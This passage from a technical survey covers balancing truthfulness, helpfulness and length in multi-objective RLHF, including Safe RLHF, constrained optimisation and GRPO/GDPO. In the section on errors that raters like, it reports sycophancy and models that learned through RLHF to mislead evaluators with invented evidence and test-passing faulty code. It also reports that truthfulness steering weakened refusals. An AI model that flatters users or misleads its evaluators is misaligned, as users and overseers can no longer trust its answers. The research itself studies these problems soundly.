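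To find unfamiliar claims, Wu and colleagues split each answer into individual claims and looked at the model's alternatives for each word. A second model sorted the alternatives into those that kept the meaning and those that contradicted it. A word's score is the probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning, divided by the total probability of both groups. If the model gives "1869" a probability of 0.6 and the contradictory "1867" a probability of 0.2, the score is $0.6/(0.6+0.2) = 0.75$. A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its word scores. They called the most uncertain quarter of claims unfamiliar and had a language model rewrite the answers without them.

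They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on LFRQA, a set of long, human-written answers, and in some runs added LIMA, a general-purpose set of detailed, helpful answers. The models then wrote biographies. They measured truthfulness as the share of claims that passed an automatic fact-check. To measure informativeness, they had GPT-4o compare each answer with one from a model trained on LIMA and told it to ignore whether the claims were true. The informativeness score is the win rate, with ties counting as half.

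| Training data | Llama, truthful | Llama, informative | Qwen, truthful | Qwen, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFRQA | 50.2 | 15.6 | 49.6 | 47.5 |
| LFRQA without unfamiliar claims | 70.5 | 10.0 | 54.4 | 39.7 |
| LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8 | 26.3 | 44.6 | 36.3 |
| LFRQA and LIMA without unfamiliar claims | 64.3 | 12.8 | 49.9 | 44.7 |

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different amounts of LFRQA and on a second task, describing things that have no Wikipedia page. Removing unfamiliar claims raised truthfulness in all 32 comparisons. It always made Llama less informative, but it made Qwen more informative in 11 of 16 comparisons. Adding LIMA always lowered truthfulness. It made Llama more informative in all eight comparisons and Qwen more informative in five of eight. The trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness was therefore consistent for Llama, the smaller model,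 but not for Qwen. Removing claims probably also shortens the training answers, so part of the gain in truthfulness may come from the models producing shorter answers.

Their second method keeps the original answers and adds a section that lists the uncertain claims. The answers stayed about as truthful and informative as before, but the lists were poor. Wu and colleagues scored them by averaging the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged. Random flagging scores 50% on this measure, and the models scored between 49% and 55%. Even the best possible cutoff on the uncertainty scores would have reached only 57% to 66%, because a model can be confident in a false claim or uncertain about a true one. A user who checked only the flagged claims would miss many of the errors.

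FLAME (Lin, Gao et al., 2024) addresses the same problem in both imitation and preference training. In a pilot experiment, fine-tuning a model on biographies written with the help of retrieved documents made it less accurate, even though those biographies were more accurate than the model's own. FLAME therefore identifies prompts that ask for facts and, for those, trains on answers the model produced before fine-tuning. It then runs DPO on two kinds of pairs, one ranked by how well an answer follows the instruction and the other by factual accuracy. The resulting model was more factual than one with standard training and followed instructions about equally well.

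Later methods use online reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding factual precision alone led the policy to write less detailed or less relevant answers, as expected from the Suez table. They added rewards for detail and relevance. Across six benchmarks, the share of false claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, while answers became 23% more detailed. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), by Chen, Asai and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 only if the checker finds no false claims in the answer. This cut the hallucination rate in long answers by 39.3% without lowering scores on instruction following, maths or code, whereas a graded factuality score made answers worse in other ways. The two papers differ on whether detail needs its own reward. Once the checker finds no false claims, an all-or-nothing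 reward gives no extra credit for dropping true ones, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting into much shorter answers.

### Errors that raters like

All these rewards depend on a person or program that can recognise an error. Human raters often can't, and some errors please them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In Anthropic's preference data, raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was among the best predictors of their choices. The researchers also tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a well-written response that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions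 the agreeable answer still won about 45% of the time. OpenAI later withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic.

Training can also make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on reading-comprehension and programming tasks, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

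Missed errors undermine the abstention rule in a way that we can calculate. Suppose raters catch a share $d$ of wrong answers and give the rest full marks. The expected reward for answering becomes

$$p + (1-p)\big[(1-d) - \lambda d\big]$$

With $\lambda = 3$ and raters who catch every error, the threshold is 75%. If they catch half of the errors, the bracket equals $-1$ and the threshold drops to 50%. If they catch a quarter, the bracket is zero and the reward always favors guessing. Raising $\lambda$ can restore the threshold on average, but the extra penalty falls only on errors that raters notice, so it also strengthens the incentive to make errors convincing.

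Later work on this problem is partly theoretical. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, without a new experiment, that rewarding long and confident answers leads a policy towards detailed fabrications. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that can't distinguish approval from accuracy. When people approve of its agreement, the agent takes this as evidence that it was right and keeps agreeing. Depending on the rewards, its sycophancy either becomes permanent or comes and goes in cycles. The paper reports that six families of existing models behaved as the theory predicts. It concludes that larger rewards for honesty may not be enough, and that developers have to change what the agent can believe about its feedback. That conclusion depends on a simplified agent and is less certain than the simpler point that feedback must distinguish true answers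 from pleasing ones.

### Conflicts that remain when the labels are right

Better checking can remove the conflicts that come from faulty labels. If a rater prefers the long Suez answer with the wrong date, helpfulness and truthfulness seem to conflict, but the long answer with the right date would be just as helpful. To estimate how much of a conflict comes from faulty labels, a team can have raters recheck a sample of answers with sources and enough time, retrain the reward model on the corrected labels, and see whether the trade-off shrinks.

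Even perfect labels don't remove the conflict between helpfulness and truthfulness when the policy's answers are uncertain. If each of its answers to 100 questions has a 60% chance of being correct, answering them all yields about 60 correct answers and 40 errors, while abstaining yields neither. Even if raters catch every error, someone still has to decide whether 60 correct answers are worth 40 errors. The conflict gets smaller only if the policy learns more, retrieves information, or gets better at identifying which of its answers are wrong. Truthfulness can also conflict with brevity even when labels are accurate, since a correct answer may need a qualification that makes it longer, and a length penalty can reduce accuracy.

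Sometimes the conflict is inside the network. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making a model more truthful can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. They trained a small add-on to make Llama 3 8B give false answers, which gave them a direction in the model's internal activations. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction made answers more truthful, but the model also complied with more harmful requests from the AdvBench and StrongReject test sets.

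| Strength of the push towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench requests that succeeded | StrongReject requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, contributed to both false answers and refusals, so suppressing false answers also weakened refusals. Two earlier methods of making a model more truthful by editing its activations had the same effect. But a strong push in many other directions might also weaken refusals, and the experiment's only comparison was a weak push towards false answers. The experiment also edited a finished model, so it doesn't show that rewarding truthfulness during RLHF would weaken refusals. A model can in principle answer factual questions correctly and still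 refuse harmful requests, so the conflict doesn't come from the labels. Mahmoud and colleagues identify the internal features tied to refusal and prevent fine-tuning from changing them, which they report preserves refusals without increasing false answers.

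## Choosing weights, limits and priorities

Even when every score is accurate, training still has to turn the reward vector into one number, usually with a weighted sum:

$$R_w(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The table applies three sets of weights to the four Suez answers, in the order helpfulness, truthfulness, concision.

| Answer | Scores | Weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Equal weights | Weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
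|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, wrong date | (4, 1, 0) | 2.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 3.0 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.0 |
| B: one correct sentence | (3, 4, 3) | 2.1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 3.2 | 10/3 = **3.33** | 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.8 = 3.2 |
| C: long, correct | (4, 4, 1) | 2.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 = **3.7** | 9/3 = 3.00 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
| D: "I don't know" | (1, 4, 4) | 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.9 | 9/3 = 3.00 | 0.2 + 0.8 + 2.4 = **3.4** |

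B, C and D are equally truthful, so the choice among them depends only on the weights for helpfulness and concision. B scores highest of the three unless one of these weights is more than twice the other. In that case, C scores highest if helpfulness has the larger weight, and D if concision does.

Weights set how many points on one preference make up for a point on another, and weights that work on one set of answers can work badly on another. Under the first set of weights, one point of helpfulness is worth 3.5 points of truthfulness. A fifth answer that is as helpful as A, as short as B and has the wrong date would have scores of (4, 1, 3). It would get 3.3 and beat B. The first set of weights looks sensible in the table only because the table includes C, which wins. A team should therefore try its weights on pairs with a known right choice before training on them.

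Weighted sums are popular because they need no new algorithm. The average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, so combining rewards this way produces an ordinary single-reward problem. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains this for reinforcement learning in general.

### Do weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front?

According to *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), weighted sums provably can't reach the parts of a Pareto front that curve inwards. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) make the same claim in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, and it is common in this literature.

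Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, X, Y and Z, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for helpfulness and truthfulness. None of them dominates another. With weights of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on truthfulness, their weighted sums are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Either X or Y always gets at least 5, so Z never has the highest sum, whatever the weights.

But a language model can give different responses to the same prompt. A policy that gives X half the time and Y the other half averages (5, 5), which dominates Z. Once policies can randomise, Z is no longer on the front, so it is correct that maximising the weighted sum never selects it.

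This holds in general. If a policy follows $\pi_1$ with probability $t$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, its average scores are

$$\mathbf{J} = t\,\mathbf{J}(\pi_1) + (1-t)\,\mathbf{J}(\pi_2)$$

Every point on the line between two achievable outcomes is therefore achievable, so the set of achievable averages is convex and its front can't curve inwards. This still holds with the KL penalty, because a mixture's penalty is never more than the average of the two penalties. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, cite a proof that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies can be random, and give a counterexample for deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that with $K$ objectives, a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies is enough to optimise any rule that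 always scores an improvement higher.

The common claim is therefore wrong about the average scores of an unrestricted random policy, but part of it still holds because a user receives one response, not an average. If X is useful but false and Y is true but useless, a coin toss between them always gives the user a response with one of those faults, and most people would rather have Z. To favour Z, a team has to apply a non-linear rule to each response before averaging. For example, scoring each response by the lower of its two scores gives X and Y 0 and Z 4, so Z beats the coin toss. If the team averages first and then applies the same rule, the coin toss gets 5 and beats Z, which still gets 4.

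The proof also allows any probability distribution over responses, whereas a real network can represent only some of them. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't produce one that picks randomly between their answers, and always choosing the most likely next word makes the policy deterministic. Training can also get stuck. When Zhang and colleagues ran two earlier methods with weighted sums on their language-model task, changing the weights moved the results irregularly, which they attribute to the non-convex relationship between a network's parameters and its losses. That is a reason to expect trouble in training, which the next section covers, but it doesn't prove that the best policy for some set of weights is missing.

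Weights can also be hard to steer with, even when they can reach every trade-off. Without a KL penalty, the ideal policy always chooses X at $w = 0.51$ and Y at $w = 0.49$, and at exactly 0.5 every mixture of the two ties. Qiu and colleagues object to weighted sums for this reason. The KL penalty softens the jump, but perhaps not by much. If the reference model gives X, Y and Z equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, moving $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the ideal policy's probability of X from 12% to 88%.

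### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A developer may find it easier to say how truthful a model must be than how much helpfulness one point of truthfulness is worth. The ε-constraint method, which *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) traces to 1971, improves one objective and sets limits on the others:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\text{help}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{truth}}(\pi) \ge \tau$$

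The standard way to train on this is to maximise $J_{\text{help}} + \lambda\,(J_{\text{truth}} - \tau)$ and adjust $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier, along the way. (It is unrelated to the penalty for wrong answers in the previous section.) After each policy update, the team measures truthfulness and sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\tau - \text{truthfulness})\big)$$

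where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the limit is 0.9, the policy measures 0.8, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda$ is currently 1.0. The new value is $1.0 + 0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.8) = 1.05$, so truthfulness counts for slightly more in the next update. If truthfulness later rises to 0.95, $\lambda$ falls by 0.025. When the policy meets the limit with room to spare, $\lambda$ can fall all the way to zero, and training then works on helpfulness alone.

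At any moment the objective is still a weighted sum. With $\lambda = 1.05$, helpfulness has 49% of the total weight and truthfulness 51%. But the developer chooses the required level of truthfulness, and the algorithm searches for the weight that achieves it. This also removes the scale problem described in the section on reward models. If someone multiplies all the helpfulness scores by ten, the limit on truthfulness means the same as before and $\lambda$ grows to compensate.

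The limit must be achievable. If the policy can't get above 0.85, $\lambda$ keeps rising by 0.025 at every step, and helpfulness gradually stops mattering. The limit also applies only to the average, so a policy can meet a limit of 0.9 by being right about everything except medicine if medical questions make up a tenth of the prompts. Separate limits for high-stakes topics would prevent this.

### Safe RLHF

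*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses on each quality separately and marked every response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness labels trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The harm labels trained a "cost model" $C$, whose score is higher for more harmful responses. A plain Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero point, so a limit on it would be arbitrary. Dai and colleagues fixed the zero point by adding the safety labels to the loss:

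$$\mathcal{L}_C = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w\, C(x,y_w)) + \log\sigma(s_l\, C(x,y_l))\big]$$

Here $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one, and $y_w$ is the more harmful of the pair. The extra terms push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. A truthfulness limit also needs a scale with a fixed meaning, such as the share of responses in which a checker finds no false claim.

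Ideally, every response would have a cost below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost and added a constant to control how strict the limit was. They ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, and from the second round they also wrote prompts to provoke harmful answers. The crowdworkers labeled 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points above Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points above for harmlessness, equivalent to win rates of about 89% and 80%.

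Some of that improvement surely came from three rounds of fresh data. To isolate the effect of the multiplier, Dai and colleagues also trained policies on $R - \nu C$ with seven fixed values of $\nu$ between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as judge, the extreme values improved one quality at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 were better, but still worse than Safe RLHF. This is moderate evidence for adjusting the weight during training, though some untested fixed value, perhaps between 2 and 5, might have done as well.

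*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls Safe RLHF more complex and less stable than standard RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that read images, updates the logarithm of $\lambda$ to keep $\lambda$ positive and tracks a moving average of the cost. It also divides the combined update by $1 + \lambda$, since a large multiplier would otherwise make every update larger.

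*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises the more basic objection that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its limit. The paper's own method requires the model to meet the limit with high statistical confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty for falling short of the limit. In theory, this works if the penalty is larger than the multiplier would have become, but nobody knows that value beforehand. Other researchers have adapted the limit to preference pairs, as a later section explains.

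### Targets that a reward shouldn't exceed

A limit can also stop training from pushing a reward too far. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched that of a human-written line, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged several other automatic measures of wording and variety.

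When a model was trained on either reward alone, true quality rose until a turning point, called a *proxy point*, and then fell. The best pair of values for the two rewards together, found by fitting a surface to the results of these runs, differed from the two separate turning points. The rewards were correlated, so raising one changed how far it was useful to raise the other. Helpfulness and correctness are also strongly correlated, so a team that tunes each in isolation may set both targets wrongly.

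Moskovitz and colleagues' best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while making each reward equal its proxy point. The multiplier for an exact target can go negative, unlike the multiplier for a minimum, so training can push a reward back down when it overshoots. This method did slightly better than one that treated the proxy points as minimums. Both beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers gave PPO ten trial runs to find good weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. The exact-target method also held up better than fixed weights when they trained for three times as long.

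Verbosity can be too high or too low, and setting an exact target for its average doesn't ensure that each response is the right length. A policy could reach an average verbosity of 2 by writing half its answers far too long and the other half far too short. The earlier reward avoids this by measuring each response's distance from its own target.

The study used a very small model and no human ratings. A team also needs some measure of true quality to find the proxy points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later reused the method with a language-model reward model. The function that kept the multipliers between −1 and 1 made them respond too slowly, so they stayed high for too long after the policy met its target. Clipping them to that range worked better.

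Multipliers can also oscillate. Suppose the policy must choose among X, Y and Z, maximising helpfulness while keeping average truthfulness at 5 or more. The solution is to give X and Y equally often. But when $\lambda$ is below 1, the best policy always gives X, which breaks the limit and raises $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, the best policy always gives Y, and $\lambda$ falls again. The policy is right on average over training, but it may be wrong when training stops. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 doesn't help, because X, Y and all their mixtures then score equally. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses guarantees for the final policy when each of several objectives has a minimum. A KL penalty reduces the oscillation, because it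 makes the best policy for a given $\lambda$ a mixture.

### Improving the worst objective

The Tchebycheff rule starts from an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, which has the best possible score on every objective. It then minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{k}\; w_k\,\big(z_k - J_k(\pi)\big)$$

We can apply this rule to single answers by replacing $J_k$ with their scores. The ideal point for the Suez answers is (4, 4, 4). With equal weights, the largest shortfalls are proportional to 4 for A, 1 for B, and 3 for C and D, so B ranks first. With weights of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), where "I don't know" had the highest weighted sum, B and D tie at 0.6. In the example with X, Y and Z, the team chooses Z if it applies the rule to each response, and the coin toss if it applies the rule to averages.

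*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) describes weighted sums and the Tchebycheff rule as the two ends of one family. Rules in between count large shortfalls more heavily without ignoring small ones. The Tchebycheff rule counts only the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights, it therefore ties an answer scoring (1, 1, 1) with C, because the largest shortfall of each is 3 points, although C is far better on the other two objectives.

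Qiu and colleagues favour the Tchebycheff rule because its weights control the outcome more predictably. They recommend a smoothed version that distinguishes C from (1, 1, 1). A smoothed version was also the most reliable on sharply inward-curving fronts in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective reinforcement learning. The ideal point is usually unknown, so that study used the best scores seen so far in its place, updating them during training. This evidence comes from theory and from problems much simpler than training a chatbot.

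If the ideal score and the weight are the same for every objective, the rule maximises the lowest score. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this worst-case rule when a planner doesn't know which of several models of the world is right. The rule also makes sense when a developer doesn't know which objective a user cares about. But it only works if the scores are on a common scale, and it can waste training on an objective that won't improve. If truthfulness has the lowest score and the model lacks the knowledge to raise it, training will still focus on truthfulness, perhaps by teaching the model to abstain.

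### Tolerating a loss on one objective

Pareto-Lenient Consensus, the method in *Beyond Compromise*, goes the other way and lets one objective get worse if the others gain enough. It starts from each objective's advantage $A_k$, which is how much better or worse than expected a response scores. If an objective's advantage is negative, the method adds up the advantages of the others, weighted and rescaled, to get a surplus $S_k$. When the surplus is positive, the method multiplies the negative advantage by

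$$m_k = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\,S_k/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how forgiving it is. This factor is 1 when there is no surplus and approaches 0 as the surplus grows.

Suppose helpfulness and truthfulness have equal weights, a response has advantages of $+1$ and $-1$, and $T = 0.5$. A weighted sum gives $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so the response becomes neither more nor less likely. The lenient method multiplies the negative truthfulness term by 0.24, which makes the total $+0.38$. The rationale is that training on conflicting rewards can stall at a mediocre compromise, and accepting a temporary loss may lead to a better result on every objective. The paper's proof that the method escapes such points assumes much of what is in question, namely that moving in the direction the majority favours eventually raises the weighted sum.

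The experiments trained Llama 3.1 models on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 7.49 out of 10 with DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, compared with 7.03 for the best rival multi-objective method. Training without the lenient factor levelled off at lower rewards. Among the temperatures tested with humour and helpfulness, $T = 0.05$ gave the best combined score. At that temperature, even a modest surplus removes almost all of the loss.

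The lenient method is worrying for truthfulness. If a response gains 1 on helpfulness and loses 2 on truthfulness, the lenient method makes it more likely, at $+0.26$, while a weighted sum makes it less likely, at $-0.5$. A confident invention that users enjoy is this kind of response. Leniency suits objectives like humour, where a temporary loss does little harm, and a team that wants to use it could exempt truthfulness from the factor.

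Li and colleagues avoid exchange rates for most comparisons by ranking responses according to dominance. Responses that no other response in the group dominates get the largest advantage, and the weights only adjust the order within a rank. Among the Suez answers, A would come last whatever the weights. But "I don't know" would share the top rank with B and C, so choosing a useful answer would still depend on the weights.

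### What may be traded, and who should decide

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper, distinguishes objectives that a system may trade off flexibly from constraints that should stay non-negotiable. Length is clearly a flexible objective, and Safe RLHF treats harmlessness as a constraint, but truthfulness is harder to classify.

The case for a limit on truthfulness is that users can see when an answer is too long, but often can't see that it is wrong. Under a weighted sum, enough extra helpfulness always outweighs some errors, as it did for the invented fifth answer. A limit also keeps its meaning when a developer replaces the helpfulness model or adds another objective.

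The case for trading truthfulness against helpfulness is that no model is always right, so any usable limit on truthfulness permits some errors, and choosing 0.95 over 0.9 is itself a trade. The final multiplier $\lambda$ shows how much helpfulness is lost by tightening the limit. If $\lambda$ ends at 20, raising the truthfulness limit by another 0.01 would lower helpfulness by roughly 0.2 points. A developer who calls truthfulness non-negotiable still makes this trade, but without checking its size. A limit can also make a model less useful, because the model can easily meet it by abstaining, and the right limit for a medical question is too strict for a list of baby names.

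A limit seems better for truthfulness if the developer reports how much helpfulness is lost to meet it and sets different limits for different stakes. The helpfulness score also has to penalise unnecessary abstention. An absolute priority, in which helpfulness only breaks ties in truthfulness, would be too strong because scores with decimals almost never tie, so helpfulness would hardly ever count. The next section covers a milder form of priority, in which rewards count only when the answer is correct.

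Developers have a good claim to set these limits because they are responsible for the product and can measure errors over millions of answers, which no single user can. But they also gain from answers that please people, so they have a reason to set the truthfulness limit too low. Users know what they need and are affected by the result, and a novelist may reasonably want more invention than a nurse does. Their choice can still hurt others, for instance when someone posts a false claim that the model made up. This is a reason to give people outside the company a say, through regulators or public consultation, although both are slow and would struggle to set a limit for every kind of question.

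When a team trains on overall preferences, the raters decide by default how to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity, though they have the weakest claim to do so. It is more defensible to let users choose the length and level of detail, and to have the developer publish a minimum for truthfulness that users can raise but not lower. That minimum needs no exception for fiction, because an invented story isn't presented as true.

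## Running reinforcement learning with several rewards

The training algorithm rescales the rewards before using them to update the policy, so an objective can count for more or less than the weight the team chose for it. Even when the combined score rises as intended, the score on one objective can fall.

### What GRPO does to a sum of rewards

Much of this research uses GRPO. For each prompt, the policy generates $G$ responses, called *rollouts*. The usual way to train on several rewards is to add them up for each rollout, $R_j = \sum_k w_k r_{k,j}$, and then compute its advantage:

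$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that normalizing the sum of the rewards loses information. Suppose there are two yes/no rewards and two rollouts. If the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1) and the advantages are (−0.71, 0.71). If the second earns both, the totals are (0, 2), but the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.

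Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,j} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ over the rollouts for that prompt. The first pair keeps its advantages of (−0.71, 0.71), while the second gets (−1.41, 1.41). GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

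With two rollouts, both methods favour the same one in this example and differ only in how much the prompt counts relative to others. With more rollouts, GDPO can also favour different responses. Dividing by $\sigma_k$ gives reward $k$ an effective weight of $w_k/\sigma_k$, which varies from prompt to prompt. When nearly every rollout earns a yes/no reward, that reward's standard deviation is small, so a rare failure counts heavily.

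Here is an invented group of 16 rollouts, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within a length limit. Eight answers are correct, and one of them is too long. The last two columns show what happens if only correct answers can earn the length reward, which Liu and colleagues also tested.

| Rollout | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional length reward | GDPO, conditional length reward |
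|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit (7) | +1.10 | +1.22 | +1.06 | +2.07 |
| Correct, too long (1) | −0.85 | −2.78 | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| Wrong, within the limit (8) | −0.85 | −0.72 | −0.94 | −1.82 |

GRPO treats the long correct answer the same as a wrong one, because each earned one reward. GDPO penalises the correct answer almost four times as heavily as the wrong ones, because no other rollout exceeded the length limit. A developer who cares more about correctness than length would prefer GRPO's equal treatment in this case.

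GDPO doesn't separate every combination of rewards either. Liu and colleagues consider three rollouts, two of which earn only the first reward and one only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they say that GDPO would not. But with equal weights, the two normalised rewards cancel for each rollout, so GDPO's advantages are also zero.

The first experiment trained small models to call external tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 17.9% before training to 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. Correct formatting rose from 4.7% to 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish (0, 1) from (0, 2), but the model trained that way scored 0% on formatting.

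### Accuracy under a 4,000-token limit

The maths experiments more closely resemble the conflict between truthfulness and verbosity. Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on competition problems with one reward for a correct final answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. They then tested the models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, sampling 16 answers per question. The table shows DeepSeek-R1-7B's results on the AIME competition and its average over five maths benchmarks.

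| Training | AIME, correct | AIME, over the limit | Five benchmarks, correct | Five benchmarks, over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both accuracy and length on AIME, but with the ordinary length reward, both methods left the 7B model less accurate than before training. Accuracy also fell for the other two models, from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and 56.9% with GDPO for Qwen3-4B, and from 29.8% to 23.1% with GRPO and 29.4% with GDPO for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. Comparing only the two methods hides this loss. The loss may be acceptable, since the 7B model exceeded the length limit on most AIME questions before training and almost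 never did after training with GDPO.

When the 1.5B model was trained with GRPO and GDPO, both methods reached a nearly full length reward within about 100 steps, and accuracy dropped over the same period. GDPO then recovered more of the lost accuracy than GRPO did. GRPO became unstable after about 400 steps, when its accuracy began to fall and its longest responses grew again.

### Why halving the length weight changed little

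To make length matter less, Liu and colleagues lowered its weight from 1 to 0.5 and kept the weight on correctness at 1. On AIME, the share of the 7B model's answers over the length limit rose only from 2.1% to 2.3% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% with GDPO. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points with GRPO and 0.7 with GDPO. Many more answers exceeded the limit only when the length weight was 0.25, with the share reaching 4.9% for GRPO and 3.9% for GDPO.

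Liu and colleagues attribute this to one reward being easier to earn than the other. Any model can learn to stop sooner, but learning to solve harder problems takes much longer, so the model earns the easier reward first, even when that reward has a reduced weight. The formulas suggest two further reasons.

When every rollout for a question is wrong, their total rewards differ only in the length term, $w_{\text{len}}\, r_{\text{len}}$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these totals, which cancels $w_{\text{len}}$, so a weight of 0.01 would push the policy towards short answers on that question as strongly as a weight of 1. This happens most on hard questions, where the model most needs to reason at length.

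With GDPO, the weight doesn't cancel, but it has to be small enough to offset the division by a small standard deviation. In the invented group of 16, the long correct answer ranks above the wrong ones only when the length weight is below about 0.48. At a weight of 0.5, its advantage is −0.91, compared with −0.84 for a wrong answer. At 0.25, it is +0.03, compared with −0.91. The threshold depends on how many rollouts are correct and how many are too long.

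### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

A conditional reward sets a priority directly:

$$\tilde r_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and within the limit} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the invented group, this ranks short correct answers first, long correct answers second and wrong answers last under both methods. If all the rollouts for a question are wrong, they all get zero, so the policy isn't pushed to make wrong answers shorter.

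With GDPO, the conditional reward raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, 2.3 points above its accuracy before training. That 2.3-point gain is weak evidence of better reasoning, because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. It is more convincing that the conditional version beat the model before training on all five benchmarks while keeping far more answers within the limit.

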